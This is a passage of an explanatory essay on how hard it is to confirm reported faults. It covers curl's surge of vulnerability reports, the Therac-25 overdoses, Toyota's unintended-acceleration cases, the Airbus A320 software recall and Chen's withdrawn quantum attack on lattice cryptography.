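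Some readers suggested charging people to submit reports. One commenter on Brockmeier's article proposed a $10 fee, with $20 back if the project accepts the report. A reporter would profit only if the project accepted more than half of their reports. Before AI, one in six reports to curl was valid on average, and someone with that record would lose about $6.67 per report. The fee would deter careless people, but also many useful ones. A commenter on Stenberg's WebSocket post pointed out that employees who find a flaw at work may have no way to pay.

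### Better reports and more of them

By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, about twice as many as in 2025 and four to five times as many as in 2024, and Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them. When a higher share of reports are valid, maintainers spend less time checking for each flaw they confirm, but their total workload doesn't fall if the number of reports rises as well. Valid reports also need fixes and public announcements, which false ones don't.

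The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July and used the time to rest and work on neglected features. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) and his other posts from that period, Stenberg wrote that the break had gone well, though he couldn't yet know whether attackers had benefited from it.

The curl team can confirm a flaw quickly when a report comes with good evidence. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported that a malicious server could make curl use memory it had already freed during an upload, and in some circumstances make it run the server's code. She supplied everything needed to reproduce the problem, and the team confirmed it within hours. Stenberg praised the report in a post that appears alongside *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The team rated the flaw high severity, only the third with that rating since 2021, and moved up the next release to fix it.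 It did not rate the flaw critical because a successful attack would need an upload of roughly the right size and a particular arrangement of memory, and an attempt would more likely just crash curl.

Most reports now come with a way to reproduce the problem, but the team still has to decide whether the problem is a vulnerability. In April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then decided it was just a bug, according to *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. On November 5, OSS Scanner, the Anthropic service that Tong had used, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The team agreed that five were vulnerabilities and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

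If each check took two hours, the checking took 18 hours for each of those five vulnerabilities. Counting all 41 real problems, it took about 2.2 hours each, although many were ones that no user had ever run into. Stenberg said the reports were of high quality but classified things as vulnerabilities far too readily, and he was considering whether curl should leave the service if its findings stayed so trivial.

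By then the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than its paid program had in nearly five years. The team had also started to raise the threshold for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. It can't simply ignore the least serious ones, because the CVE program has an appeals process, and another organization could list a flaw that curl had refused to list.

Since October 26, people have had to report flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub, where anyone can help check them. Only the more serious ones stay private. Stenberg hopes this will spread the work among more people, though he doesn't expect it to reduce the total. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the lesser flaws before users receive a fix.

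## Therac-25: overdoses the manufacturer could not reproduce

When a report to curl includes a way to trigger the problem, the security team can test it. Testing is much harder if the failure depends on timing, because someone can repeat every step correctly but at the wrong speed. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), more than once told a hospital that an overdose was impossible.

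*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government records. Its account of AECL's software development has gaps, partly because, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents.

### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumors with a beam of accelerated electrons. For deeper tumors, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter that evened them out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did. If that beam reached a patient without the target and filter in the way, the dose could be lethal.

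A turntable held the equipment for each mode. In the electron position, magnets spread the beam over a safe area. In the X-ray position, the target and filter sat in the beam's path. A third position held a mirror and an ordinary light, which let the operator see where the beam would land. The computer moved the turntable and read three small switches to check its position.

The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if something was wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, which one programmer had written over several years, partly from older code. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number.

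AECL installed eleven machines, which stopped so often that operators took little notice. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After a fault that the software treated as minor, the operator could resume treatment by pressing P, up to five times before the machine required a full reset.

### Marietta, Hamilton and Yakima

On June 3, 1985, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a red-hot sensation during an electron treatment near her collarbone. She told the technician, "You burned me," and the technician replied that this wasn't possible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later AECL's engineers said it couldn't. The company didn't investigate, even after the woman sued it that November. Still eventually estimated that she had received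 one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

On July 26, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, shut down five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator repeatedly pressed P, with the same result each time, until the machine required a reset. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer that November, but the overdose had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a hip replacement had she lived.

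AECL couldn't reproduce the Hamilton failure. It suspected that one of the turntable switches had briefly failed, so its engineers wired in that fault and found that a wrong signal from a single switch could leave the turntable's position ambiguous. AECL corrected this weakness, but nobody had shown that a switch failed in Hamilton. AECL's quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the switch were "inconclusive", and the company told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause. It nevertheless told hospitals that its changes had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

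Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL got this number by multiplying the small probability of a switch failure by the probabilities that other safeguards would fail too. Even if it were right about switches, such a calculation would not apply to an overdose caused by software. They also point out that people can always blame a software error on a temporary hardware fault, because without a log nobody can tell whether a sensor misread, the program gave a wrong command or a motor misbehaved. The switch theory was hard to disprove because a switch that fails briefly will look fine when an engineer tests it later.

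Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to require a full reset after any dose-rate fault. AECL instead cut the number of restarts allowed from five to three. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to measure the turntable's position, but AECL didn't install one at the time.

In December 1985, a woman receiving treatment in Yakima, Washington, developed parallel red stripes on her hip. The staff suspected the slotted trays used to shape the beam, but they had already thrown hers away. They also x-rayed her heating pad and found that its wires didn't match the stripes. When they wrote to AECL, the company replied with two pages of technical reasons why the machine couldn't have caused the injury and said there had apparently been no similar ones. The staff recorded the cause as unknown. The hospital's physicist later explained that they had ruled out the accelerator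 because AECL had modified it in September and claimed the 100,000-fold improvement. That modification was based on AECL's unconfirmed diagnosis in Hamilton.

### Malfunction 54

On March 21, 1986, an experienced operator at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, prepared to give a man an electron treatment on his upper back. She typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake, and moved the cursor up to change the "x" to "e". Then she pressed Return several times to keep the other values, a shortcut AECL had added because operators complained that data entry took too long. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54".

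A sheet on the machine explained this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, so the operator pressed P to continue. The patient felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the beam struck him again. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died of complications five months later.

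The overdose itself caused the low reading. The beam was so intense that it saturated the chambers measuring the dose, which then indicated too little radiation.

Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't produce a Malfunction 54. One reportedly said the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, said AECL also told him it knew of no other overdoses, although it had investigated the Hamilton accident the previous summer. AECL suggested that the patient might have received an electric shock. An independent engineering firm found no electrical problem, Hager found the calibration satisfactory, and the center began using the machine again on April 7.

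Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another man, who had skin cancer on his face. The machine displayed Malfunction 54, and this time she heard him moaning over the repaired intercom. He died on May 1.

Hager took the machine out of service and began his own investigation with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort they got the message to appear, and found that it depended on how fast they edited the prescription. Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. He first measured a dose of 804 rads, then realized that his instrument had saturated too. After adjusting it, he measured more than 4,000 rads.

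The next day an AECL engineer called to say he couldn't reproduce the error. Hager told him to type faster. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads. Its engineers had the equipment and knew far more about the machine than Hager did, but they hadn't known that typing speed mattered.

### Eight seconds

The fault was a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. In the Therac-25, one task read the keyboard and stored the chosen mode and energy in two bytes of shared memory. A second task used one byte to position the turntable. A data-entry routine used the other byte to look up the beam settings, then set the magnets that bend the beam. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds.

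The table shows how a quick correction could go wrong. Only the eight seconds come from Leveson and Turner; the other times are illustrative.

| Time | Operator | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Types "x" | Loads X-ray settings and starts setting the magnets |
| 2 s | Reaches the bottom of the screen | Marks data entry as complete |
| 4 s | Goes back and changes "x" to "e" | Stores the new mode and moves the turntable to the electron position |
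| 6 s | Returns to the bottom | Is still setting the magnets |
| 8 s | Sees that the beam is ready | Finishes the magnets and moves on with the X-ray settings |

The programmer had intended the software to catch any edits made while it was setting the magnets. The software set them one at a time, with a delay for each, and checked for edits during a delay only if a flag, a stored yes-or-no value, indicated that the magnets were being set. But the delay routine cleared the flag at the end of the first delay instead of leaving it on until the last magnet was ready, so the software missed any edit that the operator began and finished during the later delays. The screen showed electron mode and the turntable was in the electron position, but the beam had the much greater strength meant for X-rays.

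AECL corrected part of the problem by changing the software to clear the flag after all the magnets were ready. It also had to fix a related flaw in how the software tracked the cursor, which recorded that the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen but not whether it was still there.

The software could detect a change if the operator was still editing when the magnets were ready. Someone testing the machine carefully, reading each value before going on to the next, would therefore never trigger the fault. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. More hours at a careful pace would not have exposed the fault. The operators most likely to trigger it were those who had become fast through practice, and even they had to make a mistake and correct it.

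The older Therac-20 had the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy center in Chicago, tried to reproduce it after hearing about Tyler and at first couldn't. Then he noticed that his machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week, and then ran normally for months. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger linked the blown fuses to certain sequences of edits and traced them to the bug. The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so nobody had been hurt, and for years the only visible effect of the bug had been blown fuses.

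### The 256th pass

On January 17, 1987, an operator in Yakima moved the turntable to the mirror position to check a patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to the treatment position, and turned on the beam. The patient should have received 86 rads in total but may have received 8,000 to 10,000. The patient, who was already terminally ill, died in April of complications related to the overdose.

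AECL's engineers again found nothing wrong with the machine and couldn't reproduce the failure. But the operator had forgotten to remove a piece of film from under the patient. The hospital's physicist exposed new film with the turntable in the mirror position, and it appeared to match the first. This was good evidence of where the turntable had been, but it didn't explain why the software had allowed the beam to come on. AECL spent a week checking the hardware before it examined the code and found the reason.

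While the operator finished setting up, one routine ran several hundred times. Each pass added 1 to a variable, and another part of the program checked the turntable only if that variable was not zero. The variable occupied one byte, which holds numbers from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 returned it to 0. As a result, the software skipped the check on every 256th pass. If the operator gave the "set" command at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place.

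If each attempt fell on a random pass, an investigator who knew to use the "set" command but didn't know about the counter would need about 766 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure once. A programmer can confirm the flaw by reading the code alone, since 255 plus 1 doesn't fit in a byte. AECL repaired it by giving the variable a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding to it.

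The code shows that the flaw existed, and the film and the operator's account make it a convincing explanation for this overdose. Nobody knows which errors caused the injuries in Marietta and Hamilton or the earlier one in Yakima. An FDA official thought the counter fault probably caused the Hamilton overdose, but that remains a guess. Similarly, in the later dispute over Toyota's unintended acceleration, investigators never showed that a possible cause was the actual one.

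In February 1987 the FDA told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. By then an FDA director doubted that correcting the known bugs would be enough. The final repair plan, in July, added a circuit that would shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, and a separate turntable sensor like the one the Hamilton clinic's consultant had recommended in 1985. These devices could prevent an overdose, even one caused by a bug that nobody had found.

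### What a failed reproduction is worth

Failing to reproduce a fault is strong evidence against it only if the test would probably have revealed a real one. If an engineer thinks a report has a 50 percent chance of being right, a clean result lowers that chance to about 9 percent when the test would reveal a real fault nine times out of ten, but only to about 47 percent when it would reveal one just one time in ten. AECL's engineers in Tyler had almost no chance of seeing the fault at the speed they typed, so their day of clean tests should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

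Even ordinary bugs can be hard to reproduce. *ReProAgent* (2026) describes an AI system that reads bug reports and writes tests to reproduce the failures. It succeeded for 58 percent of the reports in one benchmark and 70 percent in another. Developers had already fixed these bugs, so the bugs were real even when the system failed to reproduce them. If a new report had a 50 percent chance of describing a real bug, a failed attempt by a system with the 70 percent success rate would lower that chance to about 23 percent.

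A test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the bug. In *AgentBug-Smith*, Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues (2026) automate the reproduction of bugs in software that connects AI models to tools and other services. They mention that a test may load an installed copy of the program instead of the version with the bug. They also report that people building an earlier collection of 43 such bugs spent 150 hours reproducing them, about three and a half hours per bug.

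The largest study of reports that developers couldn't reproduce is *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014). It covers 188,319 reports from five open-source projects and one company, excluding duplicates and invalid reports. Developers had closed 32,124 of them, or 17 percent, as non-reproducible at least once. The share ranged from 4 percent at the company to 28 percent for Firefox.

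The researchers then read 1,643 of these reports to find out why. In 45 percent, developers had apparently already fixed the problem while working on related bugs. Another 24 percent involved differences between the user's system and the developer's, 14 percent gave too little information, and 12 percent came from disagreements about what the software should do. Only 3 percent described failures that came and went unpredictably. These shares are rough because the sample included all 643 reports from the company but only 200 from each of the much larger open-source collections.

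Developers later marked 3 percent of the non-reproducible reports as fixed. When the researchers examined 120 of those, they found a code change for about two-thirds, which suggests that developers eventually reproduced and repaired about 2 percent of the total. Many of the other 98 percent described real bugs that had disappeared by the time anyone checked. Others may have described real bugs that nobody could fix because nobody could reproduce them.

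Timing faults may also be more common than the 3 percent figure suggests. Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio (2021), in *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?*, studied 576 reports. They classified 26 percent of those from Firefox as intermittent, but under 3 percent of those from Eclipse, a programming tool. They allowed a report to have several causes, while Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues assigned each report only one, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

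Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 13 developers about how they handle such reports. For intermittent bugs, developers ask for logs and look for colleagues who have seen similar failures, but they give the reports low priority and eventually close them if the failure doesn't return within a set period, such as 12 weeks. Borger's Therac-20 could go months without blowing a fuse, then blow fuses again when the next class of students arrived.

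## Toyota's unintended acceleration: a possible cause that was never shown to be the actual one

From 2000 to early 2010, about 3,000 Toyota owners reported unintended acceleration to the US government. Investigators confirmed two mechanical causes. Engineers working for crash victims later showed that a software failure could hold a Camry's throttle open, but nobody has shown that one did so in an actual crash. No investigator has found a Toyota that would speed out of control on demand, whereas a hospital physicist eventually learned to reproduce the Therac-25's fault by typing fast enough.

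### From the pedal to the engine

A throttle is a valve that controls how much air enters an engine, and so how much power the engine produces. In older cars, a mechanical linkage connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle. Toyota replaced the linkage with electronics in the 2002 Camry. Two sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer calculates how far to open the throttle, and a motor moves the valve.

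NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes several protections that Toyota added. If one pedal sensor fails, the computer allows only a small throttle opening. If either sensor indicates that the driver has released the pedal, the computer cuts off fuel whenever the engine runs too fast. A second processor checks the main one, and the throttle motor needs signals from both.

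A mechanic can often find a jammed linkage after a crash. A computer fault may disappear as soon as somebody restarts the car.

### Mats, sticking pedals and the wrong pedal

On August 28, 2009, four people died near San Diego when a Lexus on loan from a dealer sped out of control. The dealer had fitted it with a floor mat made for a larger model. Investigators found the accelerator pedal melted onto the mat. They also learned that three days earlier, another customer had to free the pedal from the mat to slow the same car down. *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), a report by NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, concludes that the mat had trapped the pedal. Few of the other incidents left such good evidence.

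That October, Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles to reshape or replace their pedals, and it later added 1.1 million more. In January 2010 it recalled 2.3 million vehicles, many of them the same ones, because their pedals could stick or return too slowly. NHTSA had identified only one owner's complaint that it believed involved a sticking pedal.

In most complaints, though, a car that was parked or moving slowly had surged forward, and the driver often said that the brakes did nothing. NHTSA thought that these drivers had most likely pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. An electronic fault would explain the surge but not the reported brake failure, and the brakes worked normally when anyone inspected them afterward. In 2010 NHTSA also examined cars with data recorders. In all but one, which had a trapped pedal, the recorders indicated that the driver had pressed the accelerator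 and hadn't braked until the last second or so, if at all. This evidence wasn't available for the 2005 Camry, whose recorder stored nothing from before a crash.

People who suspected the electronics pointed to the number of complaints about Toyotas, but 71 percent of them arrived after the October 2009 recall, and many described old incidents. Of the 75 fatal incidents reported by the end of 2010, 22 involved vehicles without an electronic throttle. NASA found no consistent rise in complaints when Toyota introduced electronic throttles. These figures are good evidence that electronics didn't cause most of the incidents, but they can't rule out a rare electronic fault among thousands of incidents with other causes.

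### What NASA tested

After Congress held hearings on the recalls, NHTSA asked NASA in March 2010 to examine the electronic throttle. NASA's engineers concentrated on the 2005 four-cylinder Camry. They had Toyota's drawings, more than 280,000 lines of its code and six cars from owners who had complained. They searched the code with automated tools, built computer models of the throttle control and introduced electrical faults into real cars.

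They also exposed the six cars to radio waves several times stronger than the usual certification tests require. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no throttle opened. In a setup no owner would encounter on the road, the engineers separated both pedal-sensor wires from the rest of the harness and injected a large signal directly into them, and one engine sped up.

The engineers found a defect in a pedal from one complainant's car. A tin whisker, a thin crystal that can grow out of tin plating, had connected the outputs of the two pedal sensors. In tests, a Camry with this fault could respond jerkily and reach full throttle when the driver pressed the pedal slowly, but the throttle still closed when the driver let go. The throttle could open wide by itself only if a second electrical fault occurred at the right moment and had almost exactly the right resistance. Most such faults would also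 leave a trouble code in the car's computer, and Toyota's warranty records didn't contain the codes NASA would have expected if whiskers were causing the incidents.

NASA also considered a software failure in which the main processor would open the throttle without the second processor detecting it. The engineers found nothing in the code that would start such a failure. But they couldn't observe the inside of the control computer while it ran, and they didn't study faults in its timing margins. No Camry recorded what its software was doing before an incident.

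Toyota's road testing could hardly have settled whether an electronic fault was the cause. Toyota reported 35 million miles of system tests from 2005 to 2010, while owners reported roughly one unintended acceleration per 1.4 billion miles. If an electronic fault had caused all of those incidents, the tests would have had about a 2.5 percent chance of including one. Even if the true rate were ten times as high, the chance would be only about 22 percent.

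NASA concluded that its testing and analysis had not shown Toyota's throttle electronics to be "a likely cause of large throttle openings" like those in the complaints. It also said that failing to find proof that the throttle system had caused the reported incidents "does not mean it could not occur". Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system".

The US transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, went much further. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*, he announced, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period."

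### How one bit could hold the throttle open

Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry in Oklahoma when it failed to stop on a highway off-ramp and crashed. She was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout sued Toyota, as did Schwarz's family. Their software expert, Michael Barr, had led a team that studied Toyota's code for about 18 months in a secure room. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr's slides for the 2013 trial, described a failure that NASA had looked for and not found.

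The Camry's main processor ran 24 small programs, called tasks, under an operating system that kept track of them. One task, which Barr called Task X, read the accelerator pedal and stored a throttle command in memory. Another task read that command and moved the throttle. If one bit, a single 1 or 0, changed in the operating system's records just after Task X had stored a command of 50 percent, the operating system could stop running Task X. The other task would keep reading 50 percent, so the throttle would stay half open even after the driver released the pedal.

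A hardware fault can change a bit in memory, and so can software that writes to the wrong place. Toyota kept second copies of many important values so that the computer could detect such changes, but Barr found that it kept none for the throttle command or the operating system's records. NASA had believed that the main processor's memory could correct a single changed bit. Barr said that it couldn't, and that NASA had been misinformed. He also calculated that one area of working memory could become 94 percent full, while Toyota had told NASA 41 percent. If that area overflowed, the software could overwrite the operating system's records.

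The car's protections could fail to respond because many of them depended on Task X. The limits on throttle opening and engine speed were part of Task X, so they would stop working when it did. The processor also had a watchdog, a timer that restarts the processor unless the software regularly resets the timer. In the Camry, a different part of the software reset the timer, so the watchdog wouldn't restart the processor if only Task X stopped.

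The second processor needed Task X to determine what the driver wanted. It had a check that could cut engine power if the driver pressed or released the brake and the main processor failed to respond. But if the driver was already braking, even lightly, when Task X stopped, this check would do nothing until the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

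Engineers tested this by stopping tasks in real Camrys. In one test, with the cruise control set to 68 miles per hour, the throttle stuck and the car accelerated for 30 seconds, passing 90 miles per hour without triggering any protection. When they stopped each of the 24 tasks in turn, the car failed to detect 15 of the stoppages in at least one test, although most of those tasks handled functions such as spark plug timing. The tests are strong evidence of what can happen once Task X stops, but they don't show how often a bit changes in ordinary driving, or that one changed in Bookout's car.

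Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also testified for the plaintiffs, about arbitrary faults and single points of failure (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). Designers of safety-critical systems have to assume that parts will sometimes fail in unexpected ways, and make sure that no single failure can cause a disaster. By that standard, the Camry's design was unsafe whether or not a bit had ever changed on the road.

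### Toyota's answer and the verdict

Toyota's lawyers argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake and braked too late. According to Barr's slides, Toyota's software expert said that the throttle system had several layers of protection, including a brake check that engineers had designed for that purpose. Barr replied that the layers had gaps, and that nobody would deliberately design a protection that required drivers to stop braking. He said that most of his other findings had received no answer from the expert, but this is an opponent's account of Toyota's case.

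Barr acknowledged that he couldn't be certain which software defect was responsible. He thought the failure of Task X was more likely than not, partly because other explanations seemed to fit badly. Photographs showed no sign of a trapped pedal, inspectors found no mechanical fault, and an eyewitness said Bookout was braking. Another expert had concluded that the car would have stopped in a shorter distance if its throttle had been closed.

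The car also left two long skid marks on the ramp. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm that investigates product safety, quotes the plaintiffs' lawyer as saying that Toyota "just couldn't explain those away". The marks show that Bookout was braking when the car made them, but not which pedal she had pressed a few seconds earlier, let alone whether a bit in the computer's memory had changed.

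On October 24, 2013, the jury found against Toyota, awarded $3 million and decided the company had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled the case within hours, before the jury could add punitive damages. About two weeks before the verdict, Claims Journal (2013) reported that Toyota had won both injury cases that juries had decided since the recalls, and that a third jury was still deliberating.

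An engineer who later reviewed the trial materials thought the jury had been persuaded by technical arguments that sounded convincing but didn't hold up. In his critique, published in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), he disclosed that several carmakers had hired his company after he did the review. Barr and Koopman had worked for the plaintiffs, so readers have reason to check the technical details on both sides rather than rely on anyone's authority.

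A federal judge in California was stricter about a similar claim in a case over another 2005 Camry crash. According to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013), the judge allowed much of the expert evidence but excluded testimony about a "full-throttle bug" because experts could have tested for it and hadn't. The judge also excluded several opinions about what had ultimately caused the crash.

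In March 2014, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a US Justice Department criminal case accusing it of misleading the public about floor mats and sticking pedals. Toyota admitted making misleading statements, but the settlement didn't concern software and isn't evidence that the electronic throttle caused any crash.

### Proving a defect, a danger and a cause

Anyone with access to the Camry's code can check whether Toyota kept a second copy of the throttle command. Engineers can stop Task X in a test car to see whether its failure can hold the throttle open. But tests on other Camrys can't show that this happened on the off-ramp in Oklahoma. That would require evidence from Bookout's car on that day, and its computer hadn't kept any.

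Suppose drivers pressing the wrong pedal caused 990 of 1,000 similar crashes and software caused the other 10. If the details of one crash are ten times as likely with a software failure as with a pedal mistake, the chance that software caused it rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. Software becomes the more likely explanation only if the details are more than 99 times as likely with a software failure. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, which is a large part of why experts could agree on much of what the code did and still disagree about what caused the crash.

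Engineers, regulators and juries also need different evidence to act. An engineer can reject a design before any accident because a single fault could make it dangerous. To force a recall, NHTSA must be able to prove in court that a substantial number of failures have happened or are likely, and that they create an unreasonable risk. A civil jury has to decide only whether the claimed cause of one crash is more likely than not. Barr could therefore be right that Toyota's design was unsafe, and NHTSA could be right that it lacked grounds for a recall, even if the jury was wrong about why Bookout crashed.

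Carmakers can also reduce the danger without knowing the cause. A brake override closes the throttle when the driver brakes, and it can help whether a floor mat, a sticking pedal or the software opened the throttle. NHTSA said in 2011 that it would consider requiring one. Barr argued that Toyota could, at no extra cost per car, have programmed the second processor to restart the main one if the driver was braking and the throttle didn't close.

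### The Airbus A320

Airbus acted much sooner when one of its aircraft malfunctioned. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly pitched downward at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and without a command from the pilots. It diverted to Tampa. On November 28, Airbus told airlines to return to an earlier version of the software in one type of flight-control computer. Regulators in Europe and the United States made the change mandatory. According to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected.

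At that point, Airbus had one incident, a computer that had malfunctioned and an analysis of what might have gone wrong. The statement AirInsight reprinted says that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". This is the same kind of failure as a changed bit in a Camry. Airbus said it had identified a vulnerability in a particular combination of hardware and software, but it had not published evidence that radiation had changed a bit on the JetBlue flight.

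Airbus had good reason not to wait for such evidence. In the worst case, the elevators, which control the aircraft's pitch, could move without a command and put more stress on the airframe than it could bear. The fix was also fairly easy. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that crews could update most of the jets from the cockpit, though about 1,000 older ones would need new hardware. Within days, Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft still needed modification.

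Investigators have since established more about what happened on the flight than about why. Early reports disagreed about whether anyone had been hurt. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report of January 29, 2026 listed 22 minor injuries and a loss of about 100 feet of altitude. In May 2026, *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) still described the roles of cosmic radiation and the recent software update as suspected. A long period without another incident wouldn't confirm the diagnosis either, because a failure this rare might not have happened again even if Airbus had changed nothing.

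## Chen's claimed quantum attack on lattice cryptography

On April 10, 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024). He claimed that a quantum computer could efficiently solve a problem that many new encryption schemes rely on being hard. If he was right, those schemes had a flaw. Nobody could run his attack to check, because nobody had built a large enough quantum computer, so experts had to judge it by reading the paper. Eight days later, two of them independently found an error that Chen couldn't repair.

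### Equations with small errors

Suppose someone has two secret numbers, *x* and *y*, and publishes hints about them in arithmetic modulo 17, where only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts. The hints are 4*x* + 7*y* = 13 and 2*x* + 9*y* = 0. Ordinary algebra gives *x* = 3 and *y* = 5.

Now suppose the person adds 1 to the first answer and subtracts 1 from the second, so the hints give 14 and 16. The same algebra produces 13 and 14, far from the secret. A further hint, 6*x* + 5*y* = 9, shows that something is wrong, since 13 and 14 would give 12, but it doesn't show which hints contain errors.

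Recovering the secret from many such hints is called learning with errors, or LWE. *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, by the cryptographer Nigel Smart, describes it as a noisy version of linear algebra. With two unknowns, a computer can try all 289 pairs. Kyber, an encryption scheme approved by the US standards institute NIST, has at least 512 unknowns and uses arithmetic modulo 3,329.

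LWE is closely related to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. A set of vectors can describe the whole grid, because every point is a sum of whole-number multiples of them. As Aaronson (2024) explains in *That IACR preprint*, the grid may also contain vectors much shorter than the ones used to describe it. For example, the vectors (7, 5) and (10, 7) are fairly long, but five times the second minus seven times the first is (1, 0). Such combinations are easy to find in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the shortest vector in hundreds of dimensions, or even one reasonably close to it in length.

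Most public-key encryption in use relies on other problems, such as factoring large numbers, which a powerful quantum computer could solve efficiently. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm* that such a computer could also decrypt today's messages if somebody keeps copies. NIST therefore held a competition for replacements, and lattice schemes were the most popular kind. Researchers had found no efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems but had not proved that none exists.

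### What the claim covered

Chen claimed that a quantum computer could solve LWE in polynomial time if the modulus (17 in the example) is large enough compared with the errors. An earlier theorem of Oded Regev's implies that a quantum computer would then also be able to estimate the length of the shortest vector in any *n*-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about *n*^4.5. That estimate is very loose, but the factors guaranteed by known efficient algorithms grow almost exponentially with *n*.

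Chen wrote in the paper that the algorithm couldn't break Kyber. Even with small errors, the algorithm would need a modulus of at least about *n*², ignoring constants and logarithms. For the smallest version of Kyber, *n*² is 262,144, far above its modulus of 3,329.

Dilithium, a digital signature scheme that NIST had also approved, seemed more at risk. On NIST's discussion forum, D P (2024) asked whether Chen's algorithm was valid and how much risk it posed. Danilo Gligoroski replied that Dilithium's modulus, 8,380,417, was larger than *n*² for every version, and asked whether this was a serious threat. Zhao Yunlei answered that Chen's condition depended on the number of equations, which has to be larger than *n*. For the smallest version of Dilithium, that number would be roughly 23,500, and its square is more than 550 million, far above the modulus. Divesh Aggarwal thought the discussion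 was premature. If the result was correct, he wrote, follow-up work would break most lattice schemes, so the important thing was to check the result.

Smart found it harder to determine what the claim covered. On April 15 he thought the attack should apply to BGV, a scheme for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Two days later, after working through the paper's conditions, he concluded that it didn't apply to BGV, Kyber, Dilithium or TFHE (another scheme for encrypted computation) as used in practice.

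### The error in Step 9

Chen's algorithm repeats a nine-step quantum routine about *n* times. Each run should produce one linear equation about the secret, this time without an error, so that ordinary algebra can recover the secret.

A quantum state assigns each possible measurement result a complex number called an amplitude, which determines how likely that result is. Amplitudes can reinforce or cancel each other, and an operation called the quantum Fourier transform uses this to reveal repeating patterns.

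In Step 1, the algorithm prepares a state whose possible results lie along a line in the direction of the secret vector. Steps 2 to 6 apply several Fourier transforms, adjust the amplitudes and measure part of the state. With the right settings, the amplitudes gather in small, evenly spaced clumps. Step 7 rounds each clump to its center, which leaves multiples of the secret vector, all shifted by the same unknown offset. Step 8 extracts some information about the offset without disturbing the state. Step 9 should then produce the equation.

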